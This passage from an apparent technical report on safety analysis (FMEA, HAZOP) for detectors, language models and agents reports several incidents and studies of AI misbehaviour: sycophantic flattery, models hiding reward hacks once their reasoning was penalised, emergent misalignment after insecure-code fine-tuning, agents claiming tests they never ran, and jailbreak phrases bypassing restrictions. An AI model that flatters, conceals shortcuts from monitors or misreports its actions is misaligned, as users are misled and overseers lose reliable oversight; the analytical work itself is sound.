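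"Part of" suggests that some labellers box only what they can see. Suppose that a car hides the lowest 40 centimetres of a man 10 metres away, and that the vehicle's camera is 1.2 metres above the road. A detector trained on such labels will end his box 40 centimetres too high. If the vehicle estimates distance from the point where the box seems to meet the road, it will place him at

10 · 1.2 ÷ (1.2 − 0.4) = 15 metres.

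The error of 5 metres is longer than the vehicle's stopping distance. An auditor who only counts missing boxes would not notice anything wrong.

For the labels, the guide word "as well as" suggests a deviation in which labellers also box people on posters or dummies in shop windows. The detector then learns to return phantoms, which the team listed under "more" in its first table. An analyst who linked the two tables by matching guide words, as in HILLS, might miss this connection. It is safer to trace each label deviation forward to the detector's boxes and see which deviations it could produce there.

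### HAZOP and pipeline FMEA compared

A team is more likely to find the crashed detector, the misleading "cyclist" label and the effect of the delay with a HAZOP than with a pipeline FMEA, because a HAZOP examines how the code uses the boxes. In a pipeline FMEA, the team might list "inadequate hardware" under deployment, but that entry wouldn't lead them to calculate how far the vehicle travels in 300 milliseconds. A HAZOP also covers cases in which every development step went as planned but the output still doesn't suit the rest of the vehicle.

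The FMEA is better at revealing faults that leave no trace in the output. If the test photographs come from the same streets as the training photographs, the detector returns the same boxes as it would after a fair test, so a HAZOP of those boxes can't reveal the problem. The same applies if the developers report only one overall miss rate. A team could find both weaknesses with a HAZOP by making testing a node, as the lifecycle level of HILLS would allow, but a pipeline FMEA lists the testing steps from the start. An FMEA also produces a ranking, however rough, while a HAZOP usually produces a long, unranked list.

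*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* reaches similar conclusions about data sets. It recommends HAZOP for requirements and design and FMEA for design and implementation, and describes HAZOP as labour-intensive and qualitative. These judgments are reasonable, but neither this study nor those on HILLS and CV-HAZOP compared the results of both methods on the same component.

### How a study goes wrong

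The number of deviations grows quickly. The example in HILLS has 11 nodes, and if each had six properties and a team applied 16 guide words to each property, there would be 1,056 combinations. Guiochet reports that the analyst of an industrial robot that carries boxes of parts among workers considered 2,520 deviations. Only 152 had a meaningful interpretation, and 86 led to a recommendation. The final list had 28 hazards.

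The work took less than half a month for each of the three robots in that study, so a large number of combinations is not a problem in itself. One trained analyst did most of it, and experts checked the results. On a robot that helps patients to walk, the method also found every hazard from an earlier workshop and some new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. But a team may lose concentration after the first thousand combinations, or stop early and never reach the labels. Starting with the flows that can cause harm most directly can reduce this risk.

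A vague intent is a more serious problem, because it makes the whole table unreliable. A team can't derive a delay from "detect pedestrians reliably", or decide whether a woman pushing her bicycle should have the label "person". A precise intent is even harder to write for a general-purpose assistant. Even a precise intent may leave out the conditions of use. Guiochet points out that his tables don't state them, although the same scenario in low light might have different deviations and consequences. For the detector, the team could apply the guide word "no" separately to darkness, rain and glare, using the entries in CV-HAZOP as prompts.

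The team members' knowledge matters as much as the procedure. Dong and colleagues warn that analysts with limited engineering experience may not carry out these analyses thoroughly enough. A team of brake and camera engineers might attribute every missed person to the camera and never ask how the labellers treated people behind cars. The team might also accept an action that only restates the goal. For example, one protection against labelling mistakes suggested in the HILLS tables is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above a set level, which includes no way to prevent or find the mistakes. A team made up only of machine-learning engineers may not know that the vehicle estimates distance from the bottom edge of a box.

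## Tracing faults in general-purpose models and agents

Few companies can afford to retrain a large language model several times to test a suspected fault. Developers often learn of a failure when users complain that the answers have got worse, and then have to work out whether the cause is in the training or in the ordinary software around the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published accounts of faults they traced. The classical chain from fault to failure fits some of these cases nearly as well as the 787's counter, but it fits less well where the fault changed what a model had learned.

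### Bugs in the software that serves a model

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported poor or inconsistent answers. These reports looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic eventually found three separate bugs in its infrastructure, the software and hardware that run a finished model for users, and explained each in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

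| Fault | What users got | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's routing software sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts | weaker answers, for up to 16% of one model's requests in the worst hour | new routing rules |
| a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious mistakes in code | a return to the old setting, and a new test for unexpected characters |
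| a mistake in the compiler for the same chips, which new code exposed | badly chosen words | a return to the old code, then a more exact method of choosing words |

The third bug follows the classical chain closely. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the serving code picks one of the most probable. A fault in the compiler, which translates this code into instructions for the chip, sometimes caused the code to produce the wrong list of most probable tokens. A workaround had kept the fault dormant. Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had solved the underlying problem, and the fault became active. The error was the wrong list, and the failure was an answer containing a word that didn't belong.

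In all three cases, the faulty part had a clear function, such as sending short requests to the servers meant for them, so engineers could say what had gone wrong and correct it without retraining the model. But finding the faults took weeks. The bugs affected different models on different hardware at different times, so users' reports seemed contradictory. Anthropic's tests didn't show the decline either, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September and closed the incident five days later.

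Anthropic also denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Users could not have checked this from the answers, since deliberately lowering quality might have produced symptoms similar to those of an unintended fault. Avizienis and colleagues distinguish faults by intent, which an analyst has to establish here from the company's records.

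### A reward that favoured agreement

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried too hard to please users, flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The failure is easy to name because OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

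The fault is much harder to identify. OpenAI trains such a model with several reward signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

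An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give an honest or a flattering answer. The main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the signal from users' feedback scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total rewards are

honest: 0.8 · (1 − w) + 0.3 · w

flattering: 0.5 · (1 − w) + 0.9 · w.

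The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once w, the weight on user feedback, exceeds one third. If one change to the training gives user feedback a weight of 0.2, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.58. If a second change adds another 0.2, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.60. A team that tested either change alone would find nothing wrong, and removing either one would put the honest answer ahead again.

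OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the fault it identifies is still a hypothesis. The company calls the explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model without each change in turn, which would have tested the explanation directly. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem more simply to too much attention to short-term feedback.

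The tests before release had mostly looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. The trial was poorly suited to revealing the fault, because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the new reward used. The pedestrian detector had a similar problem when the people who overlooked pedestrians in the training photographs also labelled the test set.

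After the release, OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the model and reading their feedback. By Sunday, 27 April, it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This ended the failure but, like restarting the 787's control units, didn't establish the cause. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics are good. Those changes address a second fault, the missing test, which is much less in doubt.

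### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that scores well without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might write one that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from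 Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Somebody who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell from about 89 to 80. On that assumption, almost all of the apparent improvement came from a change in what the model wrote, not from fewer hacks.

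This fault is easier to name than OpenAI's. The penalty was meant to discourage the shortcut, but the program that assigned it also had access to the model's reasoning. A model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. If the shortcut still earns a high score when undetected, training will favour using it without mentioning it.

Google found the effect by analysing a run it already had, and compared it with a similar run made after it had hidden the reasoning from the scoring program. Talk of hacking fell by 61% in the first run and stayed roughly constant in the second. This is a small version of the retrain-and-compare test, and two runs can differ by chance, but the gap is fairly good evidence that showing the reasoning to the scoring program caused the fall. Hiding the reasoning also repairs the training process for later models, but it doesn't repair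 a model that has already learned not to mention hacking, because that change is in its weights.

Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the written reasoning). It was at least the second independent incident at the company. Redwood Research blames Anthropic's processes and considers such a failure dangerous in more powerful systems. A pipeline FMEA could include a row for this fault, with an automatic check that the scoring program never receives the reasoning. The fault can come from an ordinary bug that an ordinary test can catch, but the usual evidence of harm may have disappeared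 once training has finished.

### Narrow training data with broad effects

A pedestrian detector misses wheelchair users if they aren't labelled with boxes in its training photographs. But bad training examples of one kind can change a language model's behaviour on subjects the examples never mention.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer whose code contained a security hole that the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example praising violence or recommending something dangerous. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

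Two comparisons help locate the cause. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the insecure code with secure code. It also disappeared when they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it openly, such as for a computer security class. So the insecure code was harmful only when the requests made the answers deceptive. An auditor who looked at the code alone could not have told the harmful data set from the harmless one.

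The figure of 20% applies to questions the researchers picked for the purpose, and the effect was weaker on other questions and in some other models. But other researchers have reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports instead of code. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reversed the effect by training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), Clarke and colleagues found in small models that the effect of bad training data can depend on the clean data mixed with it.

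Failures like these are harder to trace back to the data. When the detector misses wheelchair users, the developers know which photographs to check first, but a user who gets a cruel answer about family life has no reason to suspect a collection of programming exercises. A successful repair doesn't show which examples were at fault either, because a few hundred good examples can undo the damage without anyone removing the bad ones. The most reliable evidence comes from training with and without the suspected data, as Betley and colleagues did. This was practical because they only had to repeat a short final stage of training.

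### A good model in a faulty harness

When a language model works inside a harness, users see only the combined result. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that Claude had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

The first was Anthropic's decision on 4 March to lower the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program seem frozen. Users preferred better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, calling it the wrong trade-off. The software had done what its developers intended, so this was a fault only in the sense that their intention did not match what users needed.

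The second was an ordinary bug. From 26 March, the harness was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning just once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later step. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. An engineer could have seen the error in the conversation history, but to a user it looked like a weakness of the model. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

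The third change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing before its release on 16 April had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect and ran a wider range of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

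This was a quick form of the retrain-and-compare test. Deleting a line from a prompt takes seconds, so a company can try many variants of a harness for the cost of one training run. Anthropic could also compare Claude Code with its programming interface, through which other companies use the same models without Claude Code. The interface was unaffected, which was evidence against a general decline in the models. But the lower default and the new instruction also show why nobody can judge a prompt or a setting without considering the model, since an instruction to be brief may be harmless with one model and reduce the quality of another's work.

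### Failures that depend on a particular response

Claude Code is an agent, a system in which a language model repeatedly requests actions and a harness carries them out and returns the results. A general-purpose assistant also becomes an agent when it searches the web or sends mail. Some agent failures occur when the model gives a response that the harness handles badly, though neither part looks clearly broken on its own.

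Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, looked for such cases in the public issue reports of four projects. Codex and Gemini-CLI are programming agents from OpenAI and Google, while LangChain and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents. The researchers started with 32,373 reports, removed those that did not describe a bug or could not involve a call to a model, and kept 3,037 with enough discussion to analyse. Of these, 255 (8.4%) described bugs that depended on a particular response from the model.

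The largest group, 108 of the 255, were silent errors. The agent seemed to work normally and gave a fluent answer, but the result was wrong and no warning appeared. In one case, Codex had edited several files when its harness summarized the conversation. The summary left out the edits, so the agent made a new plan as if it had just started. In another, the agent claimed to have tested a web page in a browser, but the user had never given it access to the necessary tools, and the harness had no record of their use. The user could notice either failure only by comparing the agent's account with the files or the log. An FMEA team would have to give such failures a high detection score.

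The other reports described crashes (71), visible error messages (34), endless repetition (33) and agents that stopped responding (9). The symptom often depended on the harness. When a model supplied an unsuitable value for a tool, LangChain usually crashed. Gemini-CLI often passed the error back to the model, which could then repeat the mistake until somebody stopped it. CrewAI mostly displayed a raw error message. Sorting these reports by symptom would put similar model responses into three different classes.

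Chance makes such failures hard to reproduce. If a model gives the troublesome response in one run out of 50, a developer who repeats the task 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it (0.98²⁰). After an attempted repair, the developer would need 149 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen below one in 50. Chen and colleagues suggest recording the response and feeding it to the harness again, so that developers can test a repair without waiting for the model to produce it again.

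### Disputes over where to make the repair

In 168 of the 255 reports, users proposed a code change to the harness or complained about it, sometimes along with the model. Only seven reports contained complaints about the model alone. The developers accepted a change to the harness in 62 cases, blamed the model in 39, replied without committing themselves in 116, and did not respond in 38.

| What the model did | Reports | Silent errors | Harness changed | Developers blamed the model |
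|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignored an instruction | 67 | 54 | 11 | 22 |
| gave a tool an unsuitable value | 62 | 9 | 22 | 5 |
| answered in the wrong format | 49 | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| took a valid action that the harness could not handle | 23 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| reported something that had not happened | 20 | 18 | 1 | 5 |
| other | 34 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| All | 255 | 108 | 62 | 39 |

Developers tended to change the harness when the response broke a rule that a program can check. A harness can reject an empty file name or accept "not relevant (NO)" where it expected "NO". Code that detects a fluent but false report or an ignored instruction is much harder to write, and in those cases developers more often attributed the fault to the model. Their choice therefore probably reflects which repair was feasible as well as where the fault began.

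Open disagreement was less common than the study's emphasis on it suggests. Users wanted a change to the harness while developers explicitly blamed the model in only 19 reports (7%). In one, Codex had overwritten a user's changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that the harness check whether a file had changed before applying the model's edits. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem needed a solution in the model. In another, Codex said it was continuing to work, but its turn had already ended. A user asked for a notification whenever a run stops unexpectedly, but a developer saw little to do except train the model better.

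Both sides can be right, because they want to change different steps in the chain. A check on the file would stop a bad edit from doing damage, while better training would make the bad edit less likely. If each change would prevent the failure on its own without breaking anything else, the model and the harness both count as faults under the relative-correctness definition. Users of a public code project can't retrain OpenAI's model, so they can propose only the first kind of change, which may partly explain their preference for the harness.

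An analyst can often decide whether the model or the harness is at fault by checking what the harness was supposed to accept. In a report about Gemini-CLI, the model wrote a description of a code change that contained backticks, a kind of quotation mark. The harness passed the text to the command line, which treats words between backticks as a command, so part of the description disappeared. The model's text was valid, so the harness was at fault. When Codex claimed to have run tests that it had never run, the model had clearly failed, though a harness that compared such claims with its log might have caught the failure. Assigning fault is difficult when nobody wrote down what the model and the harness must provide to each other.

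### How the source decides which part gets blamed

Larger studies of failures seem to contradict one another about whether the model or the software around it usually causes them. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 software projects for building or running agents and sorted them into 34 types under four headings. The largest heading, infrastructure and reliability, has 155 faults, such as a package that won't install or a program that hides an error. Reasoning and control has 86, context and memory 67, and tools and integration 62.

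Shah and colleagues found that the most common root cause was a mismatch between data formats, as when one component returns an empty value and the next expects a pair of numbers. This accounted for 101 of the 361 root causes in their table (28.0%). Changes in other software that the projects relied on came second, at 21.9%. Even the 48 faults in the category for interaction with language models mostly concern the connection to the model, such as a wrong model name or token count. None of the 12 types of root cause is a flaw in what a model has learned.

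Some of these faults looked like bad behaviour by a model. In 24 cases, the agent repeated steps, lost track of the conversation or departed from its role. The root cause of half of these cases was how the software stored and updated the agent's state, as in the similar case of the deleted reasoning in Claude Code.

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues reached almost the opposite result in *RealHarm* (2025). They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported harms), social media and the news, and kept 68 conversations in which a chatbot's answers could harm the organisation that used it. They attribute 76% of these to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse by users and only 9% to technical flaws. False or invented information was the most common hazard, in over a third of the incidents. In one conversation, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician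 a terrorist.

The two studies differ in what could enter their collections in the first place.

| | Shah and colleagues | Le Jeune and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | closed issue reports and accepted code changes | publicly reported conversations |
| Who noticed the problem | mostly developers | users, journalists and the public |
| Condition for inclusion | a bug in software that uses agents | a documented conversation that could harm the deployer |
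| Evidence about the cause | discussion, error messages and often the corrected code | the conversation and public reports about it |
| Most frequent cause | mismatched data formats (28.0%) | flaws in the model (76%) |

The projects that Shah and colleagues studied contain the code around a model but usually not its weights. If a model invents a fact, the maintainers can't fix that by changing their code, so the report may stay open or be closed without a fix. The study's filters also removed problems that nobody could reproduce, which probably excluded many failures that depend on a rare response. A mismatch between data formats, by contrast, produces an error message, so a programmer can trace the mismatch and correct it.

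Public incidents tend to point to the model as the cause. Newspapers are more likely to report that a chatbot insulted a customer than that one failed to install. Readers see the conversation but not the system prompt, the log or the documents that the harness supplied. If a shop's chatbot promises a discount that doesn't exist, the model may have invented it, or the harness may have given the model last year's price list. The conversation would look the same either way. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge that their small collection lacks incidents that companies keep private, and warn against using it as a quantitative benchmark.

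Selection alone could produce a contrast of this size. Suppose that 1,000 failures occur, half caused by models and half by harnesses. If 60% of the harness failures and 5% of the model failures lead to an accepted code change, a study of code changes will include 300 harness failures and 25 model failures, so harnesses will account for 92%. If 1% of the harness failures and 4% of the model failures become public, a study of incidents will include 5 harness failures and 20 model failures, so models will account for 80%. These rates are invented, but they show that both studies could describe their own samples accurately without measuring how often models are at fault in general.

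The categories also differ in meaning. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, collected 1,268 bugs from programmers' forums and code repositories. One type, the "model bug", occurs when a developer chooses a model that can't do the job, such as a chat model to draw a picture. Le Jeune and colleagues would call it a "model flaw" when a chatbot invents facts, so the two categories should not be added together.

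Shah and colleagues asked 145 practitioners about their classification of faults, and 83.8% said it covered the faults they had encountered. Some suggested adding failures of meaning and coordination problems between agents. Failures of meaning resemble the silent errors that Chen and colleagues found, and are the faults that a collection of accepted code changes is most likely to miss.

An incident blamed on the model might still have been preventable without retraining. Le Jeune and colleagues ran their 68 conversations, and corrected versions of them, through ten moderation systems, programs that look for unacceptable content. The established commercial systems caught only 10% to 50% of the bad conversations. GPT-4o, given a description of the ten kinds of hazard, caught 61 of the 68 and wrongly flagged about 8% of the corrected ones. The researchers had derived those kinds of hazard from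 the same incidents, so the test was easier than real use would be. Still, such a check in the harness might have kept many of the failures they attribute to the model from reaching users.

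## Where FMEA and HAZOP break down for general-purpose models

Engineers use FMEA and HAZOP to list a system's hazards before it harms anybody, rather than compiling the list from past incidents. Both methods work reasonably well for the pedestrian detector, which has one job and produces one kind of output. With the general-purpose assistant, almost every step runs into difficulties. Analysts can get round some of them, but the result is usually less precise.

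### Stating the function

An FMEA team has to write down what the assistant is for, and a HAZOP team needs a design intent precise enough for guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to mean something. "Give helpful answers" is too vague for either. The right answer may also depend on why someone asks. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes an analyst at a defence agency who asks a model to summarise public reports of a chemical plant accident and then, supposedly for a training exercise, asks how to cause one. Scale AI, which trains and tests models for other companies, wants the model to answer the first request and decline the second.

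The best substitute for a stated function is a published description of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In October 2026 OpenAI removed much of the Model Spec's detailed guidance on style and reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the change, explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

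A HAZOP team can apply guide words to these values. "No honesty" suggests an assistant that claims to have run tests it never ran. "More harm minimisation" suggests one that refuses to explain how to store bleach safely. But two analysts may disagree about whether a refusal is excessive, whereas they would rarely disagree about whether a box arrived within 100 milliseconds. Replacing detailed rules with values may suit the model but make the analysts' work harder. OpenAI's firm boundaries for its models are probably the most useful part for a HAZOP, because they give a clearer baseline than values do.

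Pairs of test requests can make a vague intent more precise. In Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), every new test pairs a request the model should decline with a similar, legitimate one it should complete, so a model that refuses everything fails half the test. Each pair defines the intended behavior only for the requests it contains, and the team still has to decide what to expect in the cases between those tested.

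### Dividing the model into parts

A team can divide the assistant's harness into the code that builds prompts, the code that reads answers and the tools, but the model is much harder to divide. The hierarchical HAZOP of the underwater vehicle divided its neural network into only two blocks of layers, which the analysts named after what they thought the blocks did.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, met the same problem with text-to-image models. They found it difficult to break a model's architecture into components or to draw it as the control structure that STPA requires. They left the architecture out and applied FMEA and STPA to what surrounds the model. They drew on workshops with 15 artists, interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate these models, and published documents. One researcher led the analyses and spent 10 to 12 hours on each.

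| What they analysed | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) | Example from the FMEA | Example from the STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| preparing the training data | 22 | 22 | a filter for foreign languages removes new English words | one team sends another its filtering requirements too late |
| combining the model with two filters | 14 | 16 | the prompt filter doesn't work for Arabic written in Latin letters | a new filter blocks most of the prompts that users want |
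| a film-maker's use of the product | 11 | 9 | the artist chooses a picture that may harm some viewers | the client sends the requirements late |

Twelve of the 22 failure modes in the training data had clear social or ethical implications. One involved the foreign-language filter, and Rismani and colleagues had not seen it discussed widely. New words often come from marginalised groups. If the filter removes those words, the model can't learn to illustrate them, and artists from these groups may find the product useless. The analysts found this by going through the filtering steps one at a time, without knowing anything about the model's weights.

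The FMEA was less suited to the model itself. The product analysis treated the model as a single element with the function "generate 16 images per prompt". A model that returned 16 irrelevant pictures would fulfill this function. The analysts also considered models that make good pictures only for ideas from a dominant culture, so they must have had a broader function in mind than the one they wrote down.

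Rismani and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, and its totals don't show which method is more thorough. None of them had ten years of experience in safety engineering, the lists are not exhaustive, and the same person led both kinds of analysis. They checked the results against published discussions of image generators, but nobody has checked whether the predicted failures later occurred.

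Their approach points to a workable compromise in which the team treats the whole model as one node and examines what crosses its boundary. For the flow from the assistant's model to its mail program, the intent might be that each request to send a message names only recipients the user has approved. The guide word "more" suggests a message to the entire address book, and "before" suggests one that leaves before the user has approved it. The team can find dangerous outputs this way and add checks to the harness, but it won't learn what to change inside the model.

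### Finishing the list of failures

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes fifteen failure modes that a team could start from, divided into three groups of five. Reasoning failures include invented facts and endless loops. Input and context failures include ambiguous prompts and losing earlier parts of a conversation. System and operational failures include calls to tools that don't exist and lower quality when a company switches to a cheaper model.

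A HAZOP team could use these entries as additional guide words. They would work less well as the rows of an FMEA, because some of them can cause others. An ambiguous prompt can lead to an invented fact, for instance. Vinay also gives no frequencies that a team could use for occurrence scores. Fifteen broad headings can cover nearly every failure without helping a team foresee it. For example, "invented facts" includes both the wrong capital of Australia and the wrong dose of a drug.

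Another response is to accept that the list is incomplete and estimate how much is missing. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 in a paper on animal species, needs only a count of the kinds seen exactly once. Suppose that developers have recorded 500 failures of an assistant and sorted them into kinds, and that 15 of the failures are the only one of their kind. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is then about

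n₁ ÷ n = 15 ÷ 500 = 3%,

where n₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of failures. To see why, take any one of the 500 failures and imagine that it had arrived last. It would have been new to the developers only if no other failure was of the same kind, and this is true of 15 of the 500.

The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points if ten other kinds had occurred exactly twice. It also applies only while people use the assistant in the same way. If the developers add a mail program, the old records contain no information about failures in sending mail. Even 3% of failures can be a large number. If the 500 failures came from 20,000 conversations, the chance of a new kind in the next conversation is 15 ÷ 20,000, or 0.075%. With a million conversations a day, users would meet about 750 failures daily of kinds not on the list.

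Developers usually check test results repeatedly and stop when they are satisfied. An ordinary 95% bound isn't valid when used this way, because each check is another chance for it to be wrong. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs a bound on the chance that the next session, such as one programming task, contains a new kind of failure. This bound remains valid however often developers check it.

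The method can be explained as a series of bets. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets that each session has less than a 10% chance of turning up a new kind. The money grows by 5% after each session without a new kind and shrinks by 45% after each session with one. If the true chance is 10% or more, the bets at best break even on average, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore good evidence that the chance is below 10%. This takes 62 sessions if no new kind appears, and each new kind adds about 13 more. Because new kinds are common early in testing, the real method spreads the money over many starting times and bet sizes.

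Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of programming agents. A language model identified the failures, and a program grouped them into 538 kinds. Before testing, when every failure was new, each session had around a 15% chance of containing one. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind had fallen below 10%. Over the first 3,000 sessions, its bound on that chance held at every check in 97.3% of trials and was tighter than the ordinary Good-Turing bound.

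The result is useful but not very reassuring. After 3,000 sessions, the developers could conclude only that at most one session in ten would contain a new kind of failure. The limit is this high partly because the list divides failures into 538 kinds, and a coarser list would have fewer left to discover. Checking for failures also takes a lot of work. A variant that let an unreliable automatic judge do most of the labelling needed only 896 trusted labels, but it took 8,943 sessions.

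The method can adjust for a changed mix of tasks if the developers know how the mix has changed, but it can't account for severity. An unseen failure that deletes a database counts the same as one that misspells a variable. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an extremely rare event could do unlimited damage.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that none commits to a process for identifying entirely new kinds of risk. All twelve scored between 0% and 10% on this criterion. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may do more than it promises.

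### Scoring how often a failure occurs

A team can recheck a sample of labels to estimate how often labellers overlook a pedestrian, but how often an assistant explains how to make a poison depends on how many people ask and how hard they try to get an answer.

Suppose an unusual phrase makes an assistant ignore its restrictions, and ordinary users type it once in every 50 million requests. At 100 million requests a day, the assistant fails this way twice a day. Then someone posts the phrase on a forum, and 2,000 people each try it five times a day. The assistant now fails 10,000 times a day, 5,000 times as often as before, although its weights haven't changed. An occurrence score based on last month's records would be far too low.

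Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, make a more general criticism of attempts to calculate such risks. In a probabilistic risk analysis, the total risk per year is

R = Σ fᵢcᵢ,

where fᵢ is how often the adverse event i happens in a year and cᵢ is the harm it does each time. Analysts therefore have to list every event before they can add up the risks. Gutfraind and Bier consider this impractical for systems built on language models, particularly against attackers who adapt to the defences. An FMEA doesn't need the sum, but its occurrence scores depend on the same frequencies.

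For deliberate attacks, a team could base the occurrence score on difficulty instead of frequency. It could measure how long skilled testers need to find a way past the restrictions, and give the highest score to any method they find within a day. This is more stable than a count of past attacks, because a trick that testers find quickly would have a high score even before anyone published it. The score still depends on the testers' skill, and the team would need to revise it whenever attackers get better tools.

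Identical copies of a model cause a separate problem because they share the same weaknesses. Suppose 1,000 clinics each use a different model, and each model independently has a 1% chance of a serious weakness. About ten clinics will be affected, and the chance that 30 or more are affected is less than one in a million. If all the clinics use copies of one model, there is a 99% chance that none is affected and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. An occurrence score based on the average would be the same in both cases, because the average is ten. The 787's four control units had this problem on a much smaller scale.

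The usual remedy is variety, and Gutfraind and Bier suggest using several different kinds of filter on a language model's inputs and outputs. One advantage of identical copies is that a company that runs all of them can repair them all at once, though it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

### Scoring how bad it would be

The same wrong answer can kill somebody or do no harm. In a hypothetical case, a model gives a drug dose ten times too high for a child. A hospital uses the model in a tool that supplies the child's weight and an approved dose table, and a pharmacist checks every result. A parent asks the same model in open chat about a bottle in the bathroom cabinet, and a novelist wants the dose for a scene in a book.

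| Use of the same model | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tool with a pharmacist's check | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| open chat with a parent | 9 | 7 | 8 | 504 |
| open chat with a novelist | 2 | 7 | 8 | 112 |

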